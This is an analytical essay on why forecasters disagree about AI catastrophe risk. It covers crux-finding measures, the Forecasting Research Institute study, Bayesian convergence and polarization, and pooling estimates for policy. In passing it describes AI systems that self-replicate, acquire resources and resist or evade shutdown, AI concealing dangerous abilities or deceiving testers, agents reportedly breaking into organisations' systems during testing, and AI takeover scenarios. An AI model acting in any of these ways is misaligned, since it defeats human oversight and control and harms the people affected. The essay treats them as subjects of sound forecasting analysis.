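D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average improvement in a forecaster's log score from using p instead of q, if p is the right probability. A log score is the logarithm, here to base 10, of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. D gives more weight to changes among very small probabilities than a difference in percentage points would.

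Take the study's example of a concerned participant who puts catastrophe at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a yes. After a yes her estimate would fall to 6.2%, and after a no it would rise to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent, because they average out at her present estimate: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The yes is worth 0.0536 and the no 0.0025, so

VOI = 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.013

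An infallible oracle who told her whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.244. The question gives her about 5% of that.

The study's matching sceptic starts at 1%, and his question also has a 20% chance of a yes. His estimate would rise to 3.37% after a yes and fall to 0.41% after a no. The question is worth only 0.0023 to him, because someone at 1% already feels fairly sure of the outcome and has little left to learn. The oracle would be worth 0.024 to him, so his question provides more than 9% of the maximum, a larger share than hers. These two examples match the median of each group, so half the participants on each side had a question at least this informative for them.

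Two people can both learn a great deal from the answer to a question without, on average, moving closer together. Suppose the two participants in the example had the same question in mind. They would be 2.8 points apart if the answer were yes and 29.3 points apart if it were no. Both think a yes has a 20% chance, so the expected gap is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 = 24 points, the same as their current gap.

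The researchers' second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), deals with this. It takes the disagreement between two estimates a and b to be D(a, b) + D(b, a), which adds up what each person would gain by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. Then

VOD = disagreement now − expected disagreement after the answer

A positive value marks a convergent crux, which should bring the pair closer, and a negative value marks a divergent one. The two people may disagree about how likely a yes is, so the calculation uses a single probability derived from the geometric mean of their odds.

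In the study's illustration of a good crux, one person is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and puts the chance of doom at 60% whether it does or not. The other gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving, and puts the chance of doom at 60% if it arrives and 0.4% if it doesn't. Their disagreement about doom is now about 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.53 if it didn't. The geometric mean of their odds on AGI gives it a 50% chance of arriving, so their expected disagreement after finding out is about 0.77. The expected reduction, or VOD, is therefore about 0.52, which is 40% of their current disagreement.

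### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

No question in the real study came close to that for the typical pair. The strongest convergent crux was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The study had 11 people on each side, which made 121 possible pairs. This question, in one of two wordings, was the best convergent crux for 49 of those pairs, while the runner-up was best for seven.

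Rosenberg and colleagues give the figures for the median pair, under invented names.

| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, estimate now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The geometric mean of their odds gives a yes a 22.17% chance, and their expected disagreement then falls by 5.35%. The study converts this into a gap that shrinks from 22.7 points to 21.48. (Averaging the two gaps in points directly gives 21.7, a slightly smaller improvement.)

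The gap shrinks so little because Blake would hardly move after either answer, and Yael, by her own lights, doesn't expect to move on average. She thinks a yes has a 31.5% chance, and with that weight her two possible estimates average out at the 22.9% she started from. The expected improvement comes from giving some weight to Blake's view that a yes is less likely, which makes the reassuring answer more probable than she thinks it is:

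(31.5% − 22.2%) × (30.5 − 19.4 points) ≈ 1 point

By the same calculation, two people should expect a crux to bring them closer together if they disagree sharply about its answer and at least one of them would change their estimate a lot on learning it. Riley, who was concerned, gave the METR question a 55% chance of a yes, while Flint, a sceptic, gave it 1%. The answer would remove 23% of their disagreement.

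A very low estimate limits how much the answer to any question can be expected to change it. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that an answer will raise it to 1%, since a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate accounts for the whole 0.1%. The sceptics' median estimate if the METR question resolved yes was 1%, ten times what it would be if the question resolved no. But their median probability of a yes was only 1%, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the answer.

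The table shows how both groups answered some of the other questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the estimates in a row may not average to the group's overall estimate.

| Will this happen by 2030? | Chance: concerned / sceptics | Concerned: after yes / no | Sceptics: after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
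| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code reliably | 65% / 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| The US economy grows by 4% a year on average | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

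Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If people whose reasoning they trusted became more worried, or less, participants would probably infer that persuasive evidence had turned up, rather than simply defer to them. They had no such trust in the other side's experts, so the most divergent question was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The researchers most likely won't, which would make concerned participants more worried and leave most sceptics' views unchanged.

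People can also read the same event in opposite ways. One concerned participant would have lowered their estimate from 60% to 3% after a yes to the METR question, reasoning that a misaligned system clever enough to do these things would hide them, so a system that openly showed them was probably friendly. Another question asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, and eight thought less likely. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

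### A thousand years and a wider set of harms

The groups came much closer to agreeing when the researchers asked about a longer list of harms from AI and extended the period to the year 3023. The harms were extinction by any route, a fall in the human population to less than half its 2023 level, and a fall in well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale on which the median country had recently scored 5.7.

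| When one of these harms first becomes real | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The last row leaves a 40% chance of serious harm for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The first three rows don't add up to these totals because each is a separate median. The headline finding of 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) was that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

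Most of the convergence came from the longer list of harms. The groups' final forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed 167-fold. Their forecasts for the longer list over the same period differed less than 5-fold, and extending the period by nine centuries reduced the gap to 1.3-fold. But the groups were worried about different outcomes. Nearly all of the sceptics' 7.6% before 2100 came from futures in which some people survive. They gave 4% to widespread misery caused by people misusing AI, for instance to build a surveillance state, and about 0.06% to all the routes to extinction together. The concerned group gave 12% to AI deliberately causing extinction. The groups could therefore agree that AI has a one-in-three chance of going badly wrong within a thousand years and still want governments to prevent different things.

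Both groups also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. That is close to what Ana and Ben mean by advanced AI. Half of Ana and Ben's disagreement is about whether it will arrive, while the two groups disagreed almost entirely about what would happen afterwards.

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said never. The sceptics thought that a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. They put the chance of societies making that choice by 2100 at 20%, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

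The 405 years between those dates reflect different starting assumptions about change. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and thought extinction was the outcome that needs a long chain of events. Concerned participants started, much as Ana does, from the fate of less intelligent species, and thought survival was the outcome that needs one. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something cleverer than themselves. No forecasting question about 2030 directly tests which side is right about this.

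Definitions also caused trouble. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which AI futures are good or bad. Some participants did not think it would necessarily be bad for AI to displace people as the main force in the world. One concerned participant cut an estimate of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over without soon killing everyone, but had become no more hopeful about who would be in charge. The estimate fell partly because of which bad futures the study counted, the kind of difference that banning a contested word can expose.

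### How far to trust the numbers

Twenty-two people can't represent everyone who has a view on AI. The institute chose them because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups is a product of recruitment. It also looked for people who would argue politely and well, so less patient opponents might converge even less. When the researchers resampled the participants to see how much the ranking depended on chance, only a few questions reliably kept their places, including the one about alignment researchers.

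The conditional estimates are less reliable than the headline ones. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant gave existential catastrophe a 37% chance if this happened. When the same question was asked again with an hour to answer, the median answer in this group was 17%. The first answer fits the idea that the disasters would be a sign of worse to come, and the second fits the idea that they would frighten governments into acting.

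People may also be poor at predicting how they will react. Concerned participants mostly said new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but during those eight weeks several lowered their estimates because politicians had started to take notice.

### What has happened to the questions since

Most of the study's questions stay open until 2030, but some evidence is already available. On the METR question, it makes a yes more likely but does not clearly establish one. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading models could do many of the separate tasks involved in copying themselves to other computers, but still failed at some. In 2026 AI agents under test broke into the systems of real organisations, and so acquired resources nobody had given them. METR investigated one of these incidents. For the answer to be yes, an evaluator has to conclude that the most advanced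 models have all three abilities, including evading deactivation, under realistic conditions.

Even a clear yes might not have the effect that the participants predicted. James, one of the sceptics, pointed out that models could pass the test "only barely", that nothing in the question requires them to harm anyone, and that a yes would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. People who expect AI to be dangerous will picture a more frightening yes than those who don't, who will picture models only technically meeting the criteria. Yes is also the answer that would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, from 22.7 points to 30.3.

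The 2022 tournament's short-term forecasts have had more time to be tested. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up found that both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated AI progress. It also reports that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred. That figure is second-hand, but the tournament's mathematics forecasts also underestimated progress. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

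Superforecasters have been slower than experts to anticipate progress in AI, which weakens one argument for siding with the sceptics. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary had argued that failing to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record is a very strong sign that a case for AI risk is weak. But superforecasters earned that record mostly on political questions that were open for months. The experts' forecast for the Olympiad was also about five years too late, so they haven't shown that their longer-range forecasts deserve much trust either.

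Yudkowsky and Christiano had long disagreed about how smoothly AI would improve, with Christiano expecting steadier and more predictable progress. In 2022 they agreed to test this with a bet on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at an Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16% and Christiano put it below 8%. Yudkowsky won the bet when an AI reached that standard.

The result was about twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, a likelihood ratio of about 2. Someone undecided between their pictures of AI progress should move from even odds to 2 to 1 in favor of Yudkowsky's, or 67%. Someone who gave Yudkowsky's picture only a 10% chance should move to 18%. These shifts are small compared with the gap between Christiano's 22% for an AI takeover and Yudkowsky's near certainty of disaster. The bet was about how quickly machines would learn to do hard mathematics.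 Their dispute about danger depends far more on how hard it is to give such machines the right goals and whether people would survive the first serious failure, and a gold medal is little evidence about either.

Ana and Ben could easily make the same mistake. Suppose AI progress surprises them both, and Ben raises his chance that advanced AI arrives by 2050 from 10% to 40%, while Ana raises hers from 80% to 90%. If neither changes their view of what happens afterwards, Ben's total for catastrophe rises from 1% to 4% and Ana's from 48% to 54%. Her total is now 13.5 times his, down from 48 times, but the gap between them has grown from 47 to 50 percentage points. Their disagreement about arrival has shrunk from 8-fold to 2.25-fold, while their 6-fold disagreement about control is unchanged.

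### A crux for Ana and Ben

So their crux should be about control. They choose to ask whether, by the end of 2029, independent testers they both trust will find a leading AI system that resists shutdown in ordinary use and still does so after its developer has spent six months trying to fix it.

| | Ana | Ben | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 60% | 10% | |
| Catastrophe if advanced AI arrives, estimate now | 60% | 10% | 50 |
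| Estimate after a yes | 70% | 37% | 33 |
| Estimate after a no | 45% | 7% | 38 |

Either answer would bring them closer. The geometric mean of their odds puts the chance of a yes at 29%, so they should expect to end up about 36.5 points apart, with most of their disagreement still in place. This expected narrowing is larger than any the study found for its median pair, because Ana and Ben, who are invented, disagree sharply about the answer and are both more willing to change their minds than real people are.

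Before they rely on a crux, they can check it against this list.

1. Each person has written down the chance of a yes and their estimate after each answer. Weighted by that chance, the two estimates average out to what the person believes now.
2. At least one of them would move a long way after an answer that they think has a real chance of happening. A disaster that would convert everyone is a poor crux if nobody expects it.
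3. They disagree about how likely the answer is. If they don't, they have little reason to expect it to bring them together.
4. They agree on which answer is the bad news, and have told each other why.
5. The question bears on the part of the dispute where they are furthest apart. For Ana and Ben, a test of control is more useful than another test of mathematical ability.
6. The wording covers the feeble yes as well as the dramatic one, and names a date and a judge whom both accept.
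7. They have thought about it for an hour rather than ten minutes, and kept a dated copy of what they promised to do.

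## Judging whether evidence can settle the disagreement in time

Ana and Ben expect to be about 36.5 points apart even after they learn the answer to their crux at the end of 2029. They could then keep choosing new questions. To judge whether this will lead them to agree before governments and companies have to act, they need to know how strong each year's evidence will be and whether they will interpret it the same way.

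### How long weak evidence takes

When a person learns something new, her new odds are her old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose she gives a claim 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, and each year brings evidence that is 1.2 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. To bring her down to 10%, the evidence has to move her odds to 1 to 9, an 81-fold change. The number of years this takes is

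log 81 / log 1.2 ≈ 24

| Likelihood ratio of each year's evidence | Years to go from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 90 |
| 1.2 | 24 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1.9 |

If she starts in 2026, she reaches 10% in 2050, 20 years after Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI, which was 2030 as of November 2025. The wait could be longer, because the calculation treats each year's evidence as independent of the last, and ten tests that reveal the same flaw in the same model provide little more evidence than one.

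Suppose pessimists expect a 20% chance each year that an AI system will steal a large amount of computing power, and optimists expect a 2% chance. A year without a theft is then about 1.2 times as probable on the optimists' view as on the pessimists' (0.98/0.80). A theft is ten times as probable on the pessimists' view, so a single theft would offset the evidence from about eleven years without one.

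If two people agree about the strength of every piece of evidence, the ratio between their odds stays the same, because each piece multiplies both people's odds by the same number. In the table, Ana and Ben start from their estimates of the chance of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives, and each year they see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2.

| | Ana | Ben | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
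| Now | 60% | 10% | 50 |
| After 10 years of reassuring evidence | 20% | 2% | 18 |
| After 5 years of worrying evidence | 79% | 22% | 57 |
| After 20 years of worrying evidence | 98% | 81% | 17 |

Ana's odds are 13.5 times Ben's in every row. The gap in percentage points closes only once the evidence has pushed both probabilities towards 0% or 100%, and it can grow before then.

### What shared evidence can do

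In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a result about two people who watch the same endless stream of evidence, which eventually settles every question they care about. If they agree on what is impossible, so that neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible, each should be certain that their opinions will merge. This means that the largest gap between their probabilities for any claim will shrink towards zero. Nielsen and Stewart (2021) point out in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that agreeing on what is impossible has little to do with how close the two people's opinions are at the start. The condition can hold if one gives a claim 99% and the other 1%, but it fails if one gives 0.0001% and the other exactly zero.

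If one person's list omits an outcome, the condition can fail, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Before Ana and Ben merged their lists, Ben had no entry for people surviving without control. Suppose some evidence is 100 times more likely if that future is coming than if it isn't. It would raise Ana's probability from 16% to 95%, and Ben's from the 0.8% in the merged list to 45%. If Ben had ruled that future out, his probability would stay at zero. A catch-all entry avoids the zero but is hard to update.

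If the missing outcome is then observed, Ben has to revise his list, because updating by the usual rule would mean dividing by zero. But some outcomes can never be observed to have happened. For example, no finite set of observations could establish that people will *never* regain control, so Ben might go on excluding that possibility forever.

Suppose Ana gives this a 16% chance, and it is the only thing she thinks possible that Ben excludes. By Nielsen and Stewart's result, she should then expect an 84% chance that their opinions will merge and a 16% chance that they will disagree as much as possible, with Ana certain of something Ben is certain is false. She should give no chance to anything in between. Ben should be certain that their opinions will merge, as long as Ana has excluded nothing he thinks possible.

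Nielsen and Stewart deny that rational people must agree on what is impossible. They also stress that the theorem describes what each person should be certain of in advance and does not guarantee that they will agree.

Even when opinions merge, they can take a long time to do so. In an example from QuantEcon's economics lecture *Merging of Opinions*, two people watch the same coin. A sceptic starts by giving heads an 11% chance, and an optimist gives it 89%. After 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their forecasts for the next toss are about one percentage point apart. But they differ by 23 points on some questions about the long run, such as whether the share of heads will settle above roughly 64%. By the lecture's approximation, they would need nearly 14,000 tosses to reduce that gap to 5 points. Two forecasters could similarly agree about next year's AI models but disagree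 about the century, and they can't repeat the arrival of advanced AI thousands of times.

### What sharing opinions can do

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start from the same prior and their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

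One of his examples shows why two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Carla and Dan each estimate the chance that it is either 1 or 4. Carla learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Dan learns only whether it is the 4. The card is 1, so Carla privately estimates one half and Dan one third. Each can work out the other's estimate, but they still differ because Dan can't tell whether Carla knows his.

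When Dan announces one third, Carla learns that the card isn't 4, but she already knew it was low, so her estimate stays the same. If the card had been 3, she would now know it was 3 and drop her estimate to zero. So when she repeats "one half", Dan can rule out the 3, and he moves to one half as well. They reached agreement without showing each other any evidence, by announcing their estimates and working out what those estimates implied.

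Aumann's agreement theorem holds only under strong conditions. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four that the proof uses but the theorem doesn't state. For instance, it must be common knowledge which prior the two people share and that each updates on it by the standard rule.

Ana and Ben don't share a prior, since she starts from the fate of earlier species and he starts from past inventions. Aumann wrote that reconciling probabilities makes sense as a way of exchanging information, but not if the differences lie in people's "innate" priors. The 2023 study of sceptics and concerned participants fits this, since neither side moved much after exchanging estimates and arguments. People with a common prior and full trust in each other's reasoning should have converged, so the participants probably lacked at least one of these. Aumann allowed that ordinary disagreements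 may arise because people start from different priors or because each suspects the other of a systematic bias.

### The argument that evidence cannot settle it

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, argues that evidence will not resolve the dispute over AI. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at nearly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical because routine observations of orbits make rival models agree closely, but the author thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is not.

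The essay imagines two ideal reasoners whose frameworks resemble programming languages. Each gives a higher prior to theories that are short to write in its own language. One language has a simple term for AI systems that deceive their makers, which makes theories of doom short. The other has a simple term for institutions that keep technology in balance, which makes theories of safety short. Both kinds of theory fit everything that has happened so far, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1 and the evidence barely changes either reasoner's view. The author concludes that a precise figure for the risk reflects a person's framework more than it reflects the world.

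The number of bits needed to translate one language into the other limits how far apart the two reasoners' odds can be, but the limit is too loose to help. Each bit of difference in description length doubles the ratio between their odds. Ana's and Ben's odds differ by a factor of 13.5, which requires a difference of less than four bits, or about half a typed character.

The essay illustrates the two frameworks with hypothetical examples based on Yudkowsky, who compared AGI to an approaching asteroid, and Nick Bostrom, who compared it to risky surgery. The two men are not a good fit for these roles. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that they differ mainly over how to make the decision, and that Bostrom doesn't claim to know how likely doom is.

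A commenter objected to the main argument with another example from space. If intelligent aliens saw a meteor the size of the Moon heading for their planet, they could work out from physics that it would probably kill them, even if no meteor had ever struck the planet before. The commenter thought people can likewise learn a great deal about AI risk by studying algorithms, economics and politics, and that those who argue about doom already use such evidence. An ideal reasoner could even simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence, atom by atom, and see how they fared.

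The author replied that the aliens know how meteors work, whereas people disagree about the mechanisms that would make AI dangerous or safe. Ordinary evidence helps only if it is more probable on one view than on the other, and unlimited computing power can't replace missing evidence. The author also asked how the simulator would decide whether an arrangement of atoms counts as doom.

The commenter seems right about what is possible in principle. Whether a certain kind of training produces a deceptive system depends on what a computation does, so someone who could run that computation under known laws of physics wouldn't have to guess. Nobody can do this for a whole civilisation, but researchers can train small systems and examine them, and the results may be more probable on one view than on the other.

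### Whether rival views really fit the evidence equally well

The essay's argument depends on the evidence being almost equally probable on both views, which isn't always true in real disputes. An AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad was about twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view of AI progress as on Christiano's, although it had little bearing on how dangerous AI would be.

Replying to the commenter, the author admitted that some frameworks predict certain things more accurately than others, but argued that people can replace the part of a theory that failed and keep their prediction of catastrophe or safety. Once the theories predicting catastrophe and safety both fit the record, the evidence no longer favours either.

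However, a theory that has to be repaired still loses credibility. Suppose a theory of doom comes in two equally credible versions. In one, AI systems will be deceiving their testers by 2028, and in the other, they will hide all signs of danger until later. If 2028 passes without deception, the second version fits the record perfectly, but the theory as a whole gave that result only a 50% chance. Against a rival that predicted no deception with certainty, the theory's odds fall from even to 1 to 2. People who compare only the repaired version with the rival overlook this drop.

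The author also claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not outweigh people's priors. This is true only if the competing theories make a thousand safe years equally probable. If a theory implies a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of a thousand years without one is about 0.004%. Safe years would count against Ana's view even sooner, because she expects any disaster within ten years of advanced AI's arrival. Suppose advanced AI arrives, Ana spreads her 60% probability of catastrophe evenly over those ten years, and Ben does the same with his 10%. After five years without a catastrophe, her estimate falls to 43% and his to 5%.

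Nobody would be left to observe human extinction. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the anthropic shadow*, argues against the claim that this biases estimates from the historical record. If people instead survived but lost control, they could still notice what had happened.

Ana and Ben both expect quiet years *before* advanced AI arrives, so those years can't show whose view of what happens afterwards is right. So although the essay is wrong about a thousand years of safe advanced AI, it is close to right about the years in which people have to decide whether to build it. Evidence in those years has to come from tests, smaller accidents and research into how AI systems work, and much of it may be weak.

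### Reading one event in opposite directions

According to the essay, new evidence may also drive people further apart. In its example, a company releases a model that finds many previously unknown security flaws. People using one framework see this as a sign that AI's abilities are outpacing human control, so they raise their estimate of the risk. People using the other expect the warning to make governments take the danger seriously, so they lower theirs.

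Perfectly rational people can move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Nielsen and Stewart describe two polling experts who are forecasting an election. One gives a party a 42% chance of winning and the other gives it 58%. After learning who won the primaries, the first expert considers the party's candidate weak and lowers the estimate to 33%, while the second considers the same candidate the strongest in the race and raises it to 67%. In general, the same evidence pushes two people apart when its likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower estimate and above 1 for the person with the higher one. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that public information can push rational people's beliefs towards opposite extremes on several issues at once, and that the effect can persist.

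How long agreement takes depends heavily on the share of evidence that people read in opposite ways. Suppose one piece of evidence arrives each year and either narrows or widens the ratio between Ana's and Ben's odds by a factor of 1.2. If every piece narrows it, their 13.5-fold difference disappears in about 14 years. If 40% of the pieces widen it, the expected time is about 71 years. If half of them widen it, Ana and Ben get no closer on average.

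People disagree about which answers would be bad news, as participants in the 2023 study did about explosive economic growth. But a yes answer to the METR question would have raised the median estimate in both groups.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Both of the essay's readings fit these events, since one person could emphasise the break-in and become more worried, while another could emphasise the pause and become less worried.

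These two people have noticed different facts, though, and each can accept the other's. Suppose both had put the chance that advanced AI will try to take control at 50%, and the chance that people will fail to stop it at 40%, which makes the chance of a takeover 20%. After the incident, both raise the 50% to 60%. One of them is impressed by the pause and cuts the 40% to 30%, which lowers the chance of a takeover to 18%. The other cuts it only to 38%, which raises the chance of a takeover to about 23%. Their overall estimates have moved in opposite directions, but they agree that AI is now more likely to try to take control and that people are less likely to fail to stop it. They still disagree about how much companies learn from a scare, and they can check that against what companies do after the next one.

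In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst points out a further limit on opposite readings: people who follow the standard rule can't predict which way their own beliefs will move. So if a model that finds many security flaws would raise Ana's estimate, one that finds few has to lower it. Dorst adds that real people's beliefs often move predictably, as they sort themselves into like-minded groups. Ana and Ben can check themselves for this by writing down, before each event, how each possible result would change their estimates.

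### Catastrophes that nobody can verify

The essay's remaining argument is about catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite record can establish that a loss is permanent, because recovery might begin the year after the record ends. Anyone who estimates the risk by simulating futures has to classify each one after simulating a finite stretch of it. The author concludes that any rule for doing this will misclassify some futures, and that better rules need information that neither data nor computation can supply.

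Some error is unavoidable, but the essay's mathematics doesn't show that the error is large. The guaranteed minimum error roughly halves with each additional bit of information in the rule. For a rule of 100 bits, about as much as a dozen typed characters, the minimum is on the order of one part in 10³⁰. The actual error could be far larger, but anyone who claims it is has to identify particular futures that the rule gets wrong and explain why they are likely.

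The argument also doesn't apply to dated, observable events. A visiting spacecraft could check in 2061 whether people had died out by the end of 2060. Ana and Ben chose that date for their forecasts, so the argument doesn't affect most of their list. The exception is survival without control, which they defined as people being *unable* to take important decisions back from AI systems. That is partly a claim about what would happen later. They could replace it with a test that has a time limit, such as whether governments had tried for five years to take the decisions back and failed. Somebody could answer that question, but it would count a loss of control as a catastrophe even if people reversed it in 2070.

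We could also judge whether an event was a catastrophe by humanity's prospects at the time. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* compares definitions of this kind with definitions that depend on what eventually follows. Under a definition based on prospects, an event in 2055 could count as a catastrophe because it greatly reduced the expected value of the future, even if humanity later recovered. Nobody would have to wait forever to classify it, but someone would have to estimate humanity's prospects before and after the event, and Ana and Ben might disagree about those too.

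### Agreeing beforehand and reporting a range

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* recommends finding an observable event that people with rival views expect to come before any catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources. The two sides also have to agree beforehand which way the event would move their estimates. Years in which it doesn't happen then count as evidence too. This is a good rule for choosing a crux, but it doesn't make the evidence arrive any sooner.

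If a decision comes first, someone has to make it while the estimates are still far apart. One option is to pool them into a single figure. For the final medians of the 2023 study, 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the sceptics, the simple average is

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 ≈ 10%

The geometric mean of the odds gives a very different result. The odds are 0.25 and about 0.0012, so the pooled odds are

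√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017

which is a probability of about 1.7%.

The simple average suits a decision-maker who thinks that one of the groups has the right model but can't tell which. Awkwardly, the result depends on whether the estimates are averaged before or after updating on new evidence. If everyone then saw evidence ten times as probable if catastrophe is coming than if it is not, the groups would move to 71% and 1.2%, which average 36%. Averaging first and then updating the resulting 10% would give 53%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 15% in either order.

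The weakness of pooling by the geometric mean of the odds is that a very low estimate can dominate the result. Pooling the lowest sceptic's estimate of 0.0001% with one of 20% gives 0.05% by this method, while the simple average is 10%. An estimate of exactly zero would make the pooled figure zero whatever anyone else thought, even if the person who gave it had only left the outcome off their list.

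Neither method is neutral. A law justified only if the risk exceeds 2% would be justified using the simple average but not using the geometric mean. An adviser should therefore report the range from 0.12% to 20%, and say which method produced any single figure given with it.

### Choices that hold across the range

A government doesn't need to settle on one probability if the same choice is best at every plausible one. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this approach, varying the assumed risk from 1% to 99% and looking for the best time to develop superintelligence at each level. He likens developing it to surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die without some great advance.

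A simple version of the calculation shows why this approach can make high risks seem acceptable. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,000 years if it goes well. If it kills everyone with probability *p*, launching it now gives an average of (1 − *p*) × 1,000 years, which exceeds 40 years if *p* is below 96%. In the simplest model in Bostrom's paper, the limit is 97%. A reply in the forum discussion stressed that the limit shows only whether a launch would raise life expectancy, and that the later models allow for other considerations.

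Those models include progress in safety research and the possibility that extra years of life are worth less to people who already have many. In a passage of the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom concludes that for many settings the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

This conclusion holds for many levels of risk, but only for people who accept the values behind it. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations would count every life that extinction would prevent, and might accept a long delay to reduce the risk by a single percentage point. Bostrom left that perspective for later work, and notes in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the paper omits other important factors. In the discussion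 of the paper, a critic expected people to quote it in support of acceleration anyway. The reply was that its moral stance is one component of a more plausible view, and that Bostrom wouldn't endorse that stance all things considered. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* calls accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent. Ana and Ben can't settle this kind of disagreement by varying only the probability, so they have to vary the values as well.

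They can use the same method to compare policies. In the table, a catastrophe costs 100 units. Independent testing costs 0.01 units and cuts the risk by 30%, and a long ban on new models costs 6 units and cuts it by 80%. Each entry is the policy's cost plus the expected loss from catastrophe, so lower is better. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Chance of catastrophe with no policy | Do nothing | Testing | Long ban |
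|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 6.02 |
| 1.7% | 1.70 | 1.20 | 6.34 |
| 10% | 10.00 | 7.01 | 8.00 |
| 20% | 20.00 | 14.01 | 10.00 |

Testing is better than doing nothing in every row, so the two groups in the 2023 study could support it without agreeing on the risk. The ban is the best choice only when the risk is above about 12%. These results assume both sides accept the costs and effects. If Ben thought testing would make people careless by giving them a false sense of security, he and Ana would have to settle that first.

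Given their totals of 48% and 1%, Ana would choose the ban and Ben would choose testing. Answering their crux wouldn't change either choice. A reassuring answer would only lower Ana's total to 36% (0.8 × 45%), and a worrying one would only raise Ben's to 3.7% (0.1 × 37%), because he thinks advanced AI is unlikely to arrive by 2050. Ben would support a ban only if the answer were worrying and he also raised his estimate of the chance of arrival by 2050 to about one third. They can introduce testing now and write down that Ben would join Ana in supporting a ban if both conditions were met.
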